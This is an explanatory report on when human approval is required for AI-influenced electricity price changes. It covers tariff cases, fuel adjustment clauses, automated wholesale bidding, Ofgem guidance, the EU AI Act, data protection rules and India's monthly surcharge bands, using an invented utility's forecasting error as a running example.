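# Human approval of AI-driven electricity price changes: what needs sign-off, what does not, and whether review works

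## How electricity prices are set and where a person can approve a change

Electricity has several prices, and different bodies set them at very different speeds. A regulator may spend most of a year on a monopoly utility's charges, while a wholesale market can produce a new price every five minutes. Computer programs have calculated many of these prices for decades, and companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, AI means software that learns from data or generates text, as distinct from automation that follows a written formula. An approval gate is a point where a person must decide on a price change before it takes effect or becomes final. Some changes go through more than one gate before they reach the bill, and many go through none.

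### Four kinds of price

A tariff is the published schedule of charges that a utility or supplier applies to its customers. Where one company owns the wires or the whole supply, a public regulator usually has to approve the tariff. In this procedure, which Americans call a rate case, the utility files its costs and proposed prices, the regulator's staff and customers' representatives question both, and commissioners decide. The resulting prices typically last a year or more. PPL Electric Utilities, in Pennsylvania, filed for a general increase on 29 August 2025 and asked for it to take effect on 1 December. The company was still filing replies to other parties' objections on 7 May 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Docket Number R-2025-3057164* (2025).

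Fuel costs change too quickly for that, so regulators let utilities recover them, and some other costs, through separate pass-through charges that can change every few months. Utilities often do this through an automatic adjustment clause, which is a rule in an approved tariff that changes the price by formula without a new approval. Customers can face both kinds of increase at once. In North Carolina, the non-profit group PowerLines (2026) reports, Duke Energy's two utilities asked for over $800 million after a cold winter drove up fuel costs, while regulators were still hearing a separate $1.7 billion rate request from the same company. Adjustment clauses can also return money to customers. Under a clause in a Kentucky settlement that the utilities LG&E and KU (2025) announced, the companies track any shortfall or surplus in revenue over 13 months, then collect or return the difference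 over another 13 months, starting in November 2028.

Where suppliers compete, as in Britain, each supplier designs its own retail offers and can launch a new deal on any day. According to the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026), 38% of households had a fixed electricity tariff in December 2025. The regulator, Ofgem, caps the price for households on a supplier's default tariff. Changes in the cap usually follow wholesale costs, but with a considerable delay. *April Price Cap explained* (2026), from the trade association Energy UK, describes a jump of nearly 40% in gas prices over two weeks in January 2026. That jump could affect capped bills only from April, after an announcement that Ofgem had scheduled for 25 February.

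A dynamic tariff removes most of that delay because its retail price follows the wholesale price by the hour or faster (in Britain, by the half-hour). Few households have one. Ofgem's *State of the Market Energy Retail Highlights* (2026) counted 835,000 customers on smart time-of-use tariffs of all kinds by July 2025, including 653,000 on tariffs for electric cars, and put smart tariffs at 2.8% of the domestic market. Fewer households have a price that changes every half-hour, because many time-of-use tariffs only offer cheap hours at night.

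The wholesale market underlies all of these. In it, generators sell to suppliers at prices that last from five minutes, as in Australia's National Electricity Market, to an hour. Power stations and batteries submit bids stating how much they will supply at which price. The market operator, which runs the market, feeds the bids and a demand forecast into an optimisation program. The program finds the cheapest mix of supply that the network can carry and sets the price at the cost of meeting the last unit of demand, without anyone at the operator choosing it.

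### What AI does to these prices

Forecasting is the most widely reported use of AI. The trade publication Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities already use deep learning, a form of AI built on large neural networks, to predict demand and weather, and that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting. These forecasts can affect prices. If a utility expects to burn more gas next winter, its proposed fuel charge goes up, and a regulator who approves the charge has in effect accepted the forecast.

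*Applying Agentic AI to the Utility Rate Case Process* (2026), DTECH's notice for a conference session, says that PPL Corporation, the parent of the Pennsylvania and Kentucky utilities above, uses AI agents in rate cases to answer discovery requests, which are written questions from other parties. It says the agents do in minutes a job that had involved more than 100 employees. The speakers came from PPL and its consultant Accenture, so this is a company's account of its own success. The agents answer questions about a price that still goes before commissioners.

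Other products are advertised as doing more. WWT's *Accelerating Utility Rate Case Filings with Generative AI* offers to draft the application from a utility's earlier filings, and the consultancy EY promotes generative AI for building "more robust and evidence-backed rate proposals". These are sales pages and don't show that any utility has filed a tariff that way. Utilities do worry about other parties using AI. In August 2026, Evergy asked Kansas regulators to keep its confidential data out of AI tools (Chilson, 2026).

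American regulators are still finding out how their utilities use AI. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) invited companies to describe their use of AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and procurement. On 17 September 2026, New York ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days, Utility Dive reported. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told the publication that it used AI for customer service, inspection, mapping and spotting faulty equipment, but did not mention rates.

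It is less clear how far AI sets the prices offered to households. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for evidence, lists trading, billing, and "pricing and market operations" among the areas where British companies increasingly deploy AI, but it does not separate models that advise a pricing manager from models that change the price on their own. Ofgem's consumer guide, *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, mentions that smart meters might enable AI to offer personalised plans. Programs do set some retail prices without a person's involvement, such as dynamic tariffs that are recalculated every half-hour, but this requires only a formula, not AI.

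The best data on automation come from wholesale bidding. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) defines auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm to decide some part of a bid, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) reports that such software now makes "the vast majority" of rebids (revisions to earlier bids) by renewable and battery plants. In Europe, the EU agency that monitors wholesale energy trading, ACER, cites analyses of EPEX, one of the largest power exchanges, in its *REMIT Quarterly* (2026). They found that automated systems executed 44% of traded volume in 2020 and 70% in 2024.

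These figures measure automation. Both regulators' definitions cover simple fixed-rule scripts as well as neural networks, and nobody has published how much of the total each accounts for. In March 2026 the AER was asking companies how they used AI in bidding (AER, 2026). European records are even less complete. Only 671 of the 21,169 market participants on the EU's register have declared that they trade by algorithm, which ACER contrasts with the extensive algorithmic trading its analysts observe. Rule-breaking may not explain the whole gap, because a few big traders could account for much of the automated volume. From 29 October 2027, trade reports will include a code for the algorithm that placed the order, which should show how much trading is automated but not how much of it uses AI.

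### The parts of an approval gate

Harrow Vale Electric, an invented utility, has 500,000 household customers, each using 700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. Its forecasting model predicts higher gas prices and recommends raising the fuel charge from 4.0 to 5.2 cents per kWh. The model has counted one gas contract twice, and the correct charge is 4.4 cents. If the 5.2-cent charge takes effect, each household overpays by $5.60 a month, for a total of $2.8 million a month.

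A rule called the trigger decides which price changes go to a person for review. If the trigger is any rise of more than 10%, the proposed 30% rise goes to review. But the trigger depends on the size of the rise, not on whether the price is wrong. If gas really had become that expensive, the same 30% rise would have been correct and still gone to review, which is called a false positive. And if the correct charge had been 3.6 cents and the model had recommended 4.4, an error of the same size would have gone through without review, because 4.4 is exactly 10% above the old price.

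The reviewer in this case is an analyst at the regulator, but could equally be a manager at Harrow Vale, who would know the contracts better and have less reason to object. What the analyst can find depends on what they are shown. A one-page summary with the old charge, the new charge and a chart of gas prices will look sensible, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). The double count is visible only in the list of contracts. Many real reviewers might not be able to trace such an error. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

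The analyst has 30 days to decide. If she misses the deadline, a rule called the timeout default determines whether the proposed price of 5.2 cents takes effect or the old price of 4.0 cents stays. This rule can matter more than how good the analyst is, because an overworked office will miss some deadlines.

The next part is the power to act. An analyst who can only approve or reject must choose between two wrong prices. Rejection leaves the charge at 4.0 cents, and Harrow Vale loses $1.4 million a month on fuel it actually bought. To set the correct price of 4.4 cents, the analyst needs the power to replace the proposed price. The last part is a later audit. For a charge like this one, the audit may be a prudence review, in which a regulator checks whether a utility reasonably incurred the costs it passed to customers.

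Real gates often have only some of these parts. PPL's *Artificial Intelligence (IT 100) Policy*, dated March 2025, requires advance approval for every business use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It names the two executives who can give approval and treats no response as a refusal. But the need for approval depends on the type of AI and the sensitivity of the data, so an older predictive model that reads only ordinary business information may need no sign-off, however much its output changes a bill. The policy also requires staff to verify anything generative AI writes before the business uses it. That would cover PPL's discovery answers, but it doesn't specify a reviewer or a minimum time for this check.

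### Approval, veto and correction

A person can review the same fuel charge at three different points. If a new charge requires approval before taking effect, customers keep paying 4.0 cents until the analyst approves it, so they never pay for an error the analyst catches. But when the increase is justified, the company bears the delay, which can last months, as it did for PPL Electric.

Under a veto system, the regulator has a fixed window in which to object, and the charge takes effect if it does not. A careful analyst would stop the 5.2-cent charge under either a veto or an approval system, but if nobody reviews the filing, the charge is stopped only where the law requires approval.

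If a price is corrected only after it takes effect, customers pay 5.2 cents from the first day. If an auditor finds the double count six months later, Harrow Vale owes $16.8 million, or $33.60 a household. It can credit that to next year's bills, though some of the people who overpaid will have moved away. Correction also requires an auditor with the power to reopen the price. According to testimony to the New York State Assembly, the state's commission continues to audit and penalise utilities after approving their rates. The AER has a narrower duty to monitor and report on extreme wholesale prices. The AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000/MWh* (2025), published in November, examines individual rebids on days in July and August. Such reports may deter bad bids, but the duty to produce them does not give the AER power to refund customers.

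### Why a five-minute price cannot get the same review

PPL Electric's case had been open for 251 days when the company filed its replies in May 2026. A market that sets a new price every five minutes sets more than 72,000 prices in that time.

The Australian electricity market could hire enough people to look at every energy bid, but they would have too little time to check each one properly. The analytics firm Modo Energy (2025) found that daily bids rose from 5,000 in 2021 to 30,000 in 2025, mostly because of batteries. That is about 104 bids for every five-minute interval. If each bid got 30 seconds, eleven people working at once could keep up, and a market worth billions could pay them. But in 30 seconds a reviewer could spot an absurd number but would miss a contract counted twice, so reviewers would approve almost everything, whether or not it was sound. Longer reviews would spoil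 the bids, because batteries earn their money by reacting late, and Modo Energy calls rebids close to delivery essential.

Five-minute prices also have no safe fallback if a reviewer runs out of time. When a regulator has not finished reviewing a yearly tariff, last year's tariff can stay in force without interrupting supply. But the price from five minutes ago reflects a different level of demand and perhaps a power station that has since failed. Generators need an instruction immediately, and customers will have used the electricity before anyone could finish a review. Australia does allow a short check of prices that may have resulted from plainly wrong input data, but this check looks for data errors and is much narrower than a rate case.

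So the person decides earlier, by choosing the software's settings instead of the price. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) says that a trader often changes a setting in the bidding program, and the algorithm then writes and submits the rebid. Fluence sells such programs and was opposing a plan to make companies disclose automated rebids, so it had a motive to stress the trader's role. The submission of the same title (2026) from Neoen, a company that operates in the market, emphasises the algorithm's role more and calls the ability to "continuously re-optimise" essential for storage. Both descriptions can be true of the same battery. A trader who approves a setting also approves every bid that follows from it, including bids made hours later in conditions the trader never considered.

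## What energy regulators and AI laws require of human oversight

Ofgem, the EU and two American state commissions have all addressed AI oversight, but none of them requires a person to approve an electricity price because AI proposed it. Ofgem recommends human oversight but does not require it. The EU's AI Act requires it for a list of uses that probably doesn't include electricity pricing. Data protection law comes closest to covering prices, but only when a company sets one for a particular person, and even then a person usually reviews the price only after it has taken effect.

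### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* in 2026, updating guidance first issued in May 2025. The guidance describes good practice and isn't binding, and statutes and licences prevail where they conflict with it. It covers only AI, which Ofgem defines broadly as computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. Ofgem adds that nobody can fully test or completely explain such systems, whereas ordinary software can have a well-defined task and be fully tested. A half-hourly tariff that adds a fixed margin to the wholesale price would therefore fall outside the guidance.

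In the foreword to the guidance, Ofgem's interim chief executive mentions the growing use of AI in pricing as one reason for asking companies to be more open about their systems. The section headed "AI in pricing and trading" is short and mostly about competition law. Ofgem worries that software could fix prices or pass price information between competitors. It asks companies to assess that risk, oversee and monitor the system, and keep an audit trail showing that they tested it for such breaches. The section does not cover a supplier's model that overcharges by mistake, without collusion.

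The general advice on risk would cover such a model. Ofgem expects companies to match their controls to the likelihood and size of the possible harm, and recommends human oversight from the earliest stage. If a company relies on this oversight as a safeguard, Ofgem tells it to consider whether people might trust the AI too much or too little. Either can lead to a wrong price. At Harrow Vale, an analyst who trusts the forecasting model too much approves the 5.2-cent charge even though it counts the gas contract twice, while one who distrusts the model on principle may reject the next increase even if it is correct.

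Ofgem says reviewers need skill, knowledge, tools and authority, and it wants staff to be able to escalate outputs that look wrong, biased or opaque. It gives no method for telling which way a reviewer is biased and no acceptable rate of error. It also notes that staff may gradually lose their own skills once AI does the work. A pricing team that hasn't built a fuel charge by hand for five years will find it harder to notice a bad one.

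For forecasts, the guidance suggests using AI alongside conventional models. A second forecast could have exposed Harrow Vale's error by producing 4.4 cents where the AI produced 5.2. But if both models used the same faulty list of contracts, they would produce the same wrong number, and the analyst would have more reason to believe it.

The guidance itself carries no penalties, but breaching the obligations behind it does. Ofgem states that a company's use of AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach of its licence, which includes a duty to treat customers fairly, and that a company cannot outsource its accountability to a software vendor. Fines can reach 10% of turnover. In competition cases the courts can also disqualify directors for up to 15 years, and IT managers can be personally responsible. A British supplier is therefore responsible for an AI-set price whether or not anyone approved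 it. This gives it a reason to require human approval, but it can decide what triggers a review, who does the review and by what deadline.

### How much the software may do without asking

Ofgem also runs the AI Reg Lab, where companies test a planned use of AI against the guidance before a panel of experts. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in April, covers a February session on a generative AI system for sorting old records of network equipment. Participants said that humans must continue to oversee decisions and that operators need the skill and the power to challenge the system's output.

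Participants in the July session, which dealt with AI in large investment decisions, were blunter. The first lesson in the August findings, again published as Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), is that "AI should support decisions, not make them". Participants added that a company should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. Ofgem attributes these views to the participants and does not adopt them as policy. The views would also be hard to apply to prices that change every half-hour.

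In June 2026 Ofgem asked how companies can show that their oversight of AI works. Its call for input covered AI assurance, meaning the testing, monitoring and auditing that produce evidence about how a system performs. Ofgem acknowledged that governance and risk frameworks may not give enough confidence about performance in practice, and said companies seemed to lack a shared view of what evidence would be sufficient. It also asked what risks arise from "AI-driven pricing, segmentation or prioritisation". Ofgem proposed no new requirements. It planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026 and, if it found a strong case for guidance, to consult on the details in early 2027.

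*Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026), from the consultancy Frontier Economics, distinguishes a drafting tool whose output an employee checks from an application that may, without prior approval, switch a customer's tariff, change a payment plan or trade within limits. The distinction depends on what the company lets the software do, not on how advanced it is. At Harrow Vale, the software could put the same gas forecast in a report for the analyst, use it to propose a charge of 5.2 cents for her to approve, or use it to change the charge overnight. In the last case, customers would start paying for the double count before anyone had a chance to find it.

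Frontier Economics argues that companies should produce more evidence and set tighter limits as the software gains authority and its mistakes become harder to reverse. It suggests that a company might start with a system that only makes recommendations, then widen its powers as results come in. This approach is more useful for pricing than the Reg Lab's general principle because a company can treat a yearly tariff and a half-hourly price differently.

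Frontier also points out that having human review doesn't prove the review works, since reviewers may defer to the AI, share its biases, or lack the information, time or authority to intervene. It wants companies to test what the human changes in practice, and lists the frequency of overrides among the possible measures. But if an analyst overrides 1% of proposed prices, this could mean that the model is very good or that the analyst is paying little attention, and only an independent check of the approved prices would show which.

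Frontier also argues that review takes time, and that the delay can remove the benefit a company wanted from the software. It fears that if regulators treat every bad output as proof of a bad decision to deploy, companies will require human approval in every case or avoid useful applications. Frontier is discussing these questions with companies that plan to use AI, so it has some commercial interest in rules that leave room for judgement. Its point about paper reviews still holds, and if anything it runs against the interest of companies that would like a signature to be sufficient.

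### Whether the EU AI Act covers a pricing system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its demands on systems that it classes as high-risk. For electricity, the annex of high-risk uses lists AI that a developer intends as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply. The Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. An explanatory recital narrows the term to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres.

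A pricing model doesn't fit that description well. When Harrow Vale's model fails, each household overpays by $5.60 a month but still has power. Cases where a price change could lead to physical harm are harder. A sudden drop could make thousands of car chargers start in the same minute and overload a local transformer, and a spike in January could lead poorer households to turn off their heating. But in both cases the harm would come through other people's decisions or devices, and the recital refers to direct protection. The case for treating the software as a safety component is stronger if one program both sets the price and controls the chargers, because the part that prevents overloads might qualify.

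A wholesale market's dispatch program calculates prices as it instructs power stations. It matters a great deal to safety, but under the recital's wording it is probably not a safety component, even if the operator rebuilt it with AI, because the market cannot run without it. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so a judge could read the entry more broadly.

The annex does list AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which suggests that the legislators thought about prices and left electricity out. It also lists AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, and a recital includes electricity among the essential services that a credit score can keep a person from getting. A supplier that uses AI to score applicants before demanding a deposit or refusing them a cheap tariff is therefore probably running a high-risk system, while the AI that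 calculates the tariff probably is not. The European Commission could still add electricity pricing, because it can add uses within the areas already listed, one of which is access to essential private services.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

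Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reject an output, but it does not generally require approval before the output takes effect. It also sets no deadline for review and does not say what happens if no one reviews the output in time. The rule is much stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators were therefore willing to require prior approval, but they did not require it for credit scoring.

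None of this binds a supplier yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU agreed in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A retail system that singled out people in debt for an expensive contract might break it. Trading software also has to meet separate EU rules on algorithmic trading, whether or not it uses AI.

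### When a price is a decision about one person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The article does not mention AI, and it can cover a fixed formula in a spreadsheet as well as a neural network.

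Most electricity prices fall outside Article 22 because they are not decisions about anyone in particular. Harrow Vale's 5.2-cent charge would apply to all 500,000 households. A half-hourly tariff also gives every customer in an area the same price at the same moment, though their bills differ with their use. Article 22 becomes relevant when a supplier uses data about a person to choose that person's price. For example, a supplier might infer from meter readings and payment history that a household is unlikely to switch, and so quote it a higher rate.

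Ofgem warns in its guidance that opaque models may let suppliers infer a household's domestic and socio-economic circumstances from its consumption, and that these inferences could influence prices or tariff eligibility without the customer knowing. It recommends telling customers the main factors behind any AI-enabled decision that materially affects them.

A personal price must still have a serious effect before Article 22 applies. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a good or service. If a supplier's model charged one household five cents more per kWh than its neighbours, a household using 300 kWh a month would pay €15 extra. Few households would have to give up electricity over that, but the guidelines accept that an effect which is small for most people can be significant for someone vulnerable.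 Small sums can also matter when someone is refused a service. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, and it treated the check as an automated decision. It remains open whether an extra €15 on a monthly electricity bill would be enough.

A company can't necessarily escape the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a loan applicant's score, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

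The reasoning could extend to a software company that recommends personal prices to a supplier. If the supplier's staff accept nearly all of the recommendations, each recommendation may legally count as the decision, and the software company may have to answer for it. An organisation chart with a human at the end of the process proves little, because what counts is how staff behave.

The 2018 guidelines also describe meaningful human involvement, which must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but an employee who approves 400 personal quotes an hour has nine seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a customer's history.

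Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count.

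British law is also more permissive. In the EU, a company may take a significant decision by machine alone only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Since February 2026, companies in Britain have been allowed to do so in most cases, and they face a similar restriction mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. That restriction could still affect electricity suppliers, because many keep lists of customers who depend on medical equipment at home.

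In both places, customers can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. This can correct a price after it is set, but it is not prior approval, and it helps only customers who complain. A household that the model selected because it never switches supplier may be among the least likely to complain. Consumer law on price changes applies whether or not the price counts as an automated decision.

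### Arizona and New York

The two American proceedings collect information and so far have not affected prices. In Arizona, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a docket, or formal case file, on 24 March 2026 and promised a workshop before the end of the year. An industry opinion piece, EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove*, describes the Arizona Corporation Commission as "directing" utilities to explain how they use AI, but in its release the commission only "requests" that they take part.

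That release does not cover price setting. EEPower lists "rate recovery" as a headline issue, but this concerns how utilities charge customers for the cost of the AI itself. American regulators generally let a utility earn a return on capital investment but not on running expenses, so a utility may prefer to buy a system outright even when a cloud subscription would serve customers better. That could raise bills, but it is unrelated to whether a person checks an AI-proposed price.

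New York's September order required utilities to file inventories of their AI systems by 16 November. According to Utility Dive, they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the state's Public Service Commission will judge against commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that they will have to file twice a year after that.

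The commission defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. A forecasting model like Harrow Vale's would have to appear in the inventory even if its output only fed into a fuel charge that regulators later reviewed. The definition may also cover older statistical software that few engineers would call AI.

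The commission's concerns include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, configuration errors and cyberattacks. Utility Dive quotes it on how these could affect safety and reliability, but not on how they could affect bills. An inventory cannot stop a wrong price, but it could make one easier to find, because staff who know that a forecast came from a model can ask for its inputs. A general rate increase in either state still goes to commissioners under ordinary utility law, whether a person or a program calculated it.

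### Outcomes or fixed numbers

Ofgem's guidance, the AI Act and the data protection laws set no percentage or sum of money above which a person must approve an electricity price proposed by AI, and neither American commission has announced one. Tariff law does have numerical thresholds, but they apply whether a person or an AI proposed the price change.

Ofgem prefers to name the outcomes it wants, such as fairness and safety, and let companies decide how to reach them. It argues that fixed rules for AI would have to "account for all eventualities", which is very difficult when the technology develops so fast. EEPower similarly argues that AI changes in months while regulators take years to write a rule, so a rule built around today's systems soon becomes "compliance theater".

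Frontier Economics also opposes universal error rates and a single standard threshold, and it uses fraud detection to explain why. A more sensitive fraud alarm helps a bank catch more fraud but also blocks more honest payments. Price reviews involve the same trade-off. If Harrow Vale's regulator reviews every rise above 5%, the analyst spends more of her time on correct prices, and if it reviews only rises above 25%, she misses more errors. The best threshold differs between companies because it depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious each error is.

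The first two arguments are weaker for prices than for AI in general, because they count against rules that describe the technology. A rule that requires a person to review any rise of more than 10% does not depend on the model, so a new model would not make it obsolete. The rule doesn't have to cover every eventuality either, since it determines only which prices are reviewed and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. Frontier's argument is better, but it shows that a number may be set badly, which is also true of the thresholds that companies choose for themselves.

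When a rule sets fixed numbers, everyone can tell whether a company followed it. The supplier knows on the day whether it has to wait for approval, and a customer can check afterwards by comparing two published prices. Under an outcome-based rule, the company judges its own risk, and the regulator may learn that oversight was poor only after customers have overpaid. The company also has a reason to judge leniently, because it pays for the reviewers while its customers pay for most of the errors reviewers would have caught.

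Companies can work around a numerical threshold, however. Under a 10% trigger, Harrow Vale could raise its price from 4.0 cents to 4.4, then to 4.84 and then to 5.2 without the analyst reviewing any of the increases. A limit on the total rise over a year would catch this, but it would still miss a price that should have fallen and didn't. A company could also meet a sign-off requirement even if the person signing hadn't read anything.

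EEPower favors principles but would write one firm safeguard into law, under which any action that changes the state of the grid must trace back to a human decision or a "human-approved protocol", with a tamper-proof record of each step. Allowing a protocol is a large concession to speed because people don't have to approve each action, much as a battery trader approves settings instead of bids. A regulator could also combine firm rules and principles for prices, by setting the threshold at which a price needs review and then judging the review by how many wrong prices it stops.

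## Tariff changes that need a regulator's approval and those that do not

Tariff rules apply whether or not AI calculated the price. A general increase usually needs a regulator's order before customers pay it. Fuel charges can instead follow a formula that the regulator approved once, and in much of India they change every month. Some tariff rules also set a fixed percentage at which the regulator becomes more involved, a kind of threshold that rules on AI lack.

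### A tariff case from filing to order

In June 2024 the utility Ameren Missouri asked the Missouri Public Service Commission for another $446.2 million a year. A request like this starts from the revenue that the utility says it needs:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is the value of the power stations, wires and other equipment that customers have not yet paid off. The utility sets prices by dividing the total it needs to collect by the electricity it expects to sell, so a bad demand forecast produces a wrong price even if every cost is right. Suppose Harrow Vale needs $420 million a year for everything except fuel and sells 4.2 billion kWh, so the correct price is 10 cents per kWh. If its model forecasts sales 5% too low, the company will propose about 10.5 cents and collect $22 million too much.

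The company files written testimony to support its numbers. The regulator's staff and other parties, known as intervenors, send it questions, file their own testimony and can cross-examine its witnesses at a hearing. These filings can be long. North Carolina's attorney general filed 700 pages opposing Duke Energy's $1.7 billion request, arguing that the request could cost customers $1.4 billion in unnecessary charges over two years, according to PowerLines' *Utility Bills Are Rising* (2026).

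Indian tariff cases follow similar steps. The utility publishes its petition, the state commission invites objections and holds a hearing, and anyone unhappy with the order can appeal to a tribunal. But Bhatiani (2026), in *People Power*, reports that households and farmers take little part in many states, including Bihar and Rajasthan. Commissions there rely heavily on the utility's own data, which can make review weak despite these steps, because inflated costs are more likely to go unchallenged.

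Ameren's case ended in a settlement, which the commission approved in April 2025. The company got $355 million, or 80% of its request. It agreed not to charge customers for measures a court had ordered in a pollution case, according to the Consumers Council of Missouri's *Summary of Final Decision*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had intervened in the case, declined to sign. Its *Social Safety Net Erodes During Ameren's Latest Rate Case* (2025) calls the agreement a "black box" settlement, meaning the parties agree on a total without agreeing on each cost behind it.

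Black-box settlements save time but leave little record of how the parties reached the result. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Pennsylvania utility PECO settled an earlier case this way and must use a standard return published by the state commission when it adjusts one of its charges between cases. If Harrow Vale settled for $15 million less than it had asked for, the order would not show whether the parties had found the $22 million error in the sales forecast or had just split the difference.

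Tariff cases also have a default outcome if the regulator does not decide in time. In Missouri, the commission can suspend a proposed tariff for a total of about eleven months. If it has not decided by then, the utility's proposed prices take effect. This gives the commissioners a strong reason to finish on time and the other parties a reason to settle.

### Approving a formula instead of a price

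An automatic adjustment clause lets a utility change a charge without going through most of the usual approval procedure. In the general tariff case, the regulator decides which costs the clause covers, how the utility calculates the charge and how often the charge can change. The utility then applies the formula to its latest costs. Later, in a true-up, the regulator compares what customers paid with what the utility spent and corrects the difference in a future charge.

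Missouri's courts once considered fuel clauses unlawful because they let prices change without a case that looked at all the relevant costs. From 1979 to 2006, according to *Fuel-Cost Sharing* (2025), a guide from the American energy research group RMI, the state's utilities had to absorb changes in fuel costs themselves. The legislature allowed fuel clauses in 2005, after volatile gas prices had hurt the smaller companies. The courts' objection still has some force. If a utility's fuel costs rise by $50 million and its other costs fall by the same amount, a fuel clause would raise the price even though the utility doesn't need more money.

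A true-up makes an AI forecasting error less serious if the error affects only what customers are charged. With a true-up, Harrow Vale's books would eventually show that it had bought less gas than it had charged for, and customers would get the money back even if nobody found the double-counted contract. But if the company had trusted the forecast and bought gas it did not need, the true-up would pass that cost on to customers, and only a prudence review could prevent this.

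### India's 5% band

In December 2022, India's Ministry of Power made monthly adjustment the national rule through its Electricity (Amendment) Rules, which added Rule 14 on the fuel and power purchase adjustment surcharge. The Central Electricity Authority's *Background Note on Alternate Mechanism such as imposing a surcharge* (2025) reproduces the text and explains why it was introduced. Buying power makes up more than 75% of a distribution company's expenses, and a company that must wait a year to recover an increase in those costs has to borrow in the meantime, at its customers' expense.

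For power bought in April, the company calculates how much more it paid per kWh than the tariff order had assumed. It multiplies this by the units it bought, adds any excess transmission charges and divides the total by the units it would have sold if it had met its target for network losses. A company that loses more power than its target therefore can't charge customers for the difference. The company expresses the result as a percentage of its average price and adds it to bills in June.

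If the surcharge is 5% or less, the company bills all of it without approval. If it is higher, the company bills the first 5% and 90% of the amount above 5% without approval, and needs the state commission's approval at the yearly true-up to bill the remainder.

Costs in Maharashtra for April 2024 give a realistic number to work with. The state's surcharge came to 16.29% of revenue, according to the Central Electricity Authority. For a household with a bill of Rs 1,000 before the surcharge, the national bands would work like this:

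| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Full surcharge | 16.29% of Rs 1,000 | Rs 162.90 |
| First 5%, automatic | 5% of Rs 1,000 | Rs 50.00 |
| 90% of the rest, automatic | 0.9 × Rs 112.90 | Rs 101.61 |
| Total billed without approval | Rs 50.00 + Rs 101.61 | Rs 151.61 |
| Amount that waits for approval | Rs 162.90 − Rs 151.61 | Rs 11.29 |

The household would pay 93% of the surcharge before any regulator reviewed it. Actual bills may have differed because Maharashtra also runs a fund to smooth these charges. In late 2022, Gujarat's surcharge reached 27.73% of revenue. Under the same bands, 25.46% would have taken effect without prior approval and 2.27% would have needed approval first. The part that needs approval is always less than a tenth of the surcharge.

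The 5% threshold is therefore a weak trigger, because customers can pay a high price before the rule requires anyone to review it. The company is left short of some cash until the commission agrees, which at 16.29% in Maharashtra would have been about Rs 1.1 billion for the month. But a company with a faulty model might not notice a shortfall of that size, since the faulty bill would bring in far more than the rule held back.

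The rule relies on later correction instead. The commission must finish the true-up by 30 June after the financial year ends, so an overcharge on bills in June 2024 could go uncorrected until June 2025. The company must then refund the excess with interest at 1.2 times the usual rate, which adds a small penalty. If the company fails to calculate and bill the surcharge on time, it loses the right to recover the money, except in circumstances beyond its control.

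When the total surcharge exceeds 20% of the variable part of the approved tariff, the rule also lets the company choose to postpone some of the surcharge for up to two months to spare customers a sudden price increase. Customers pay interest on the postponed amount.

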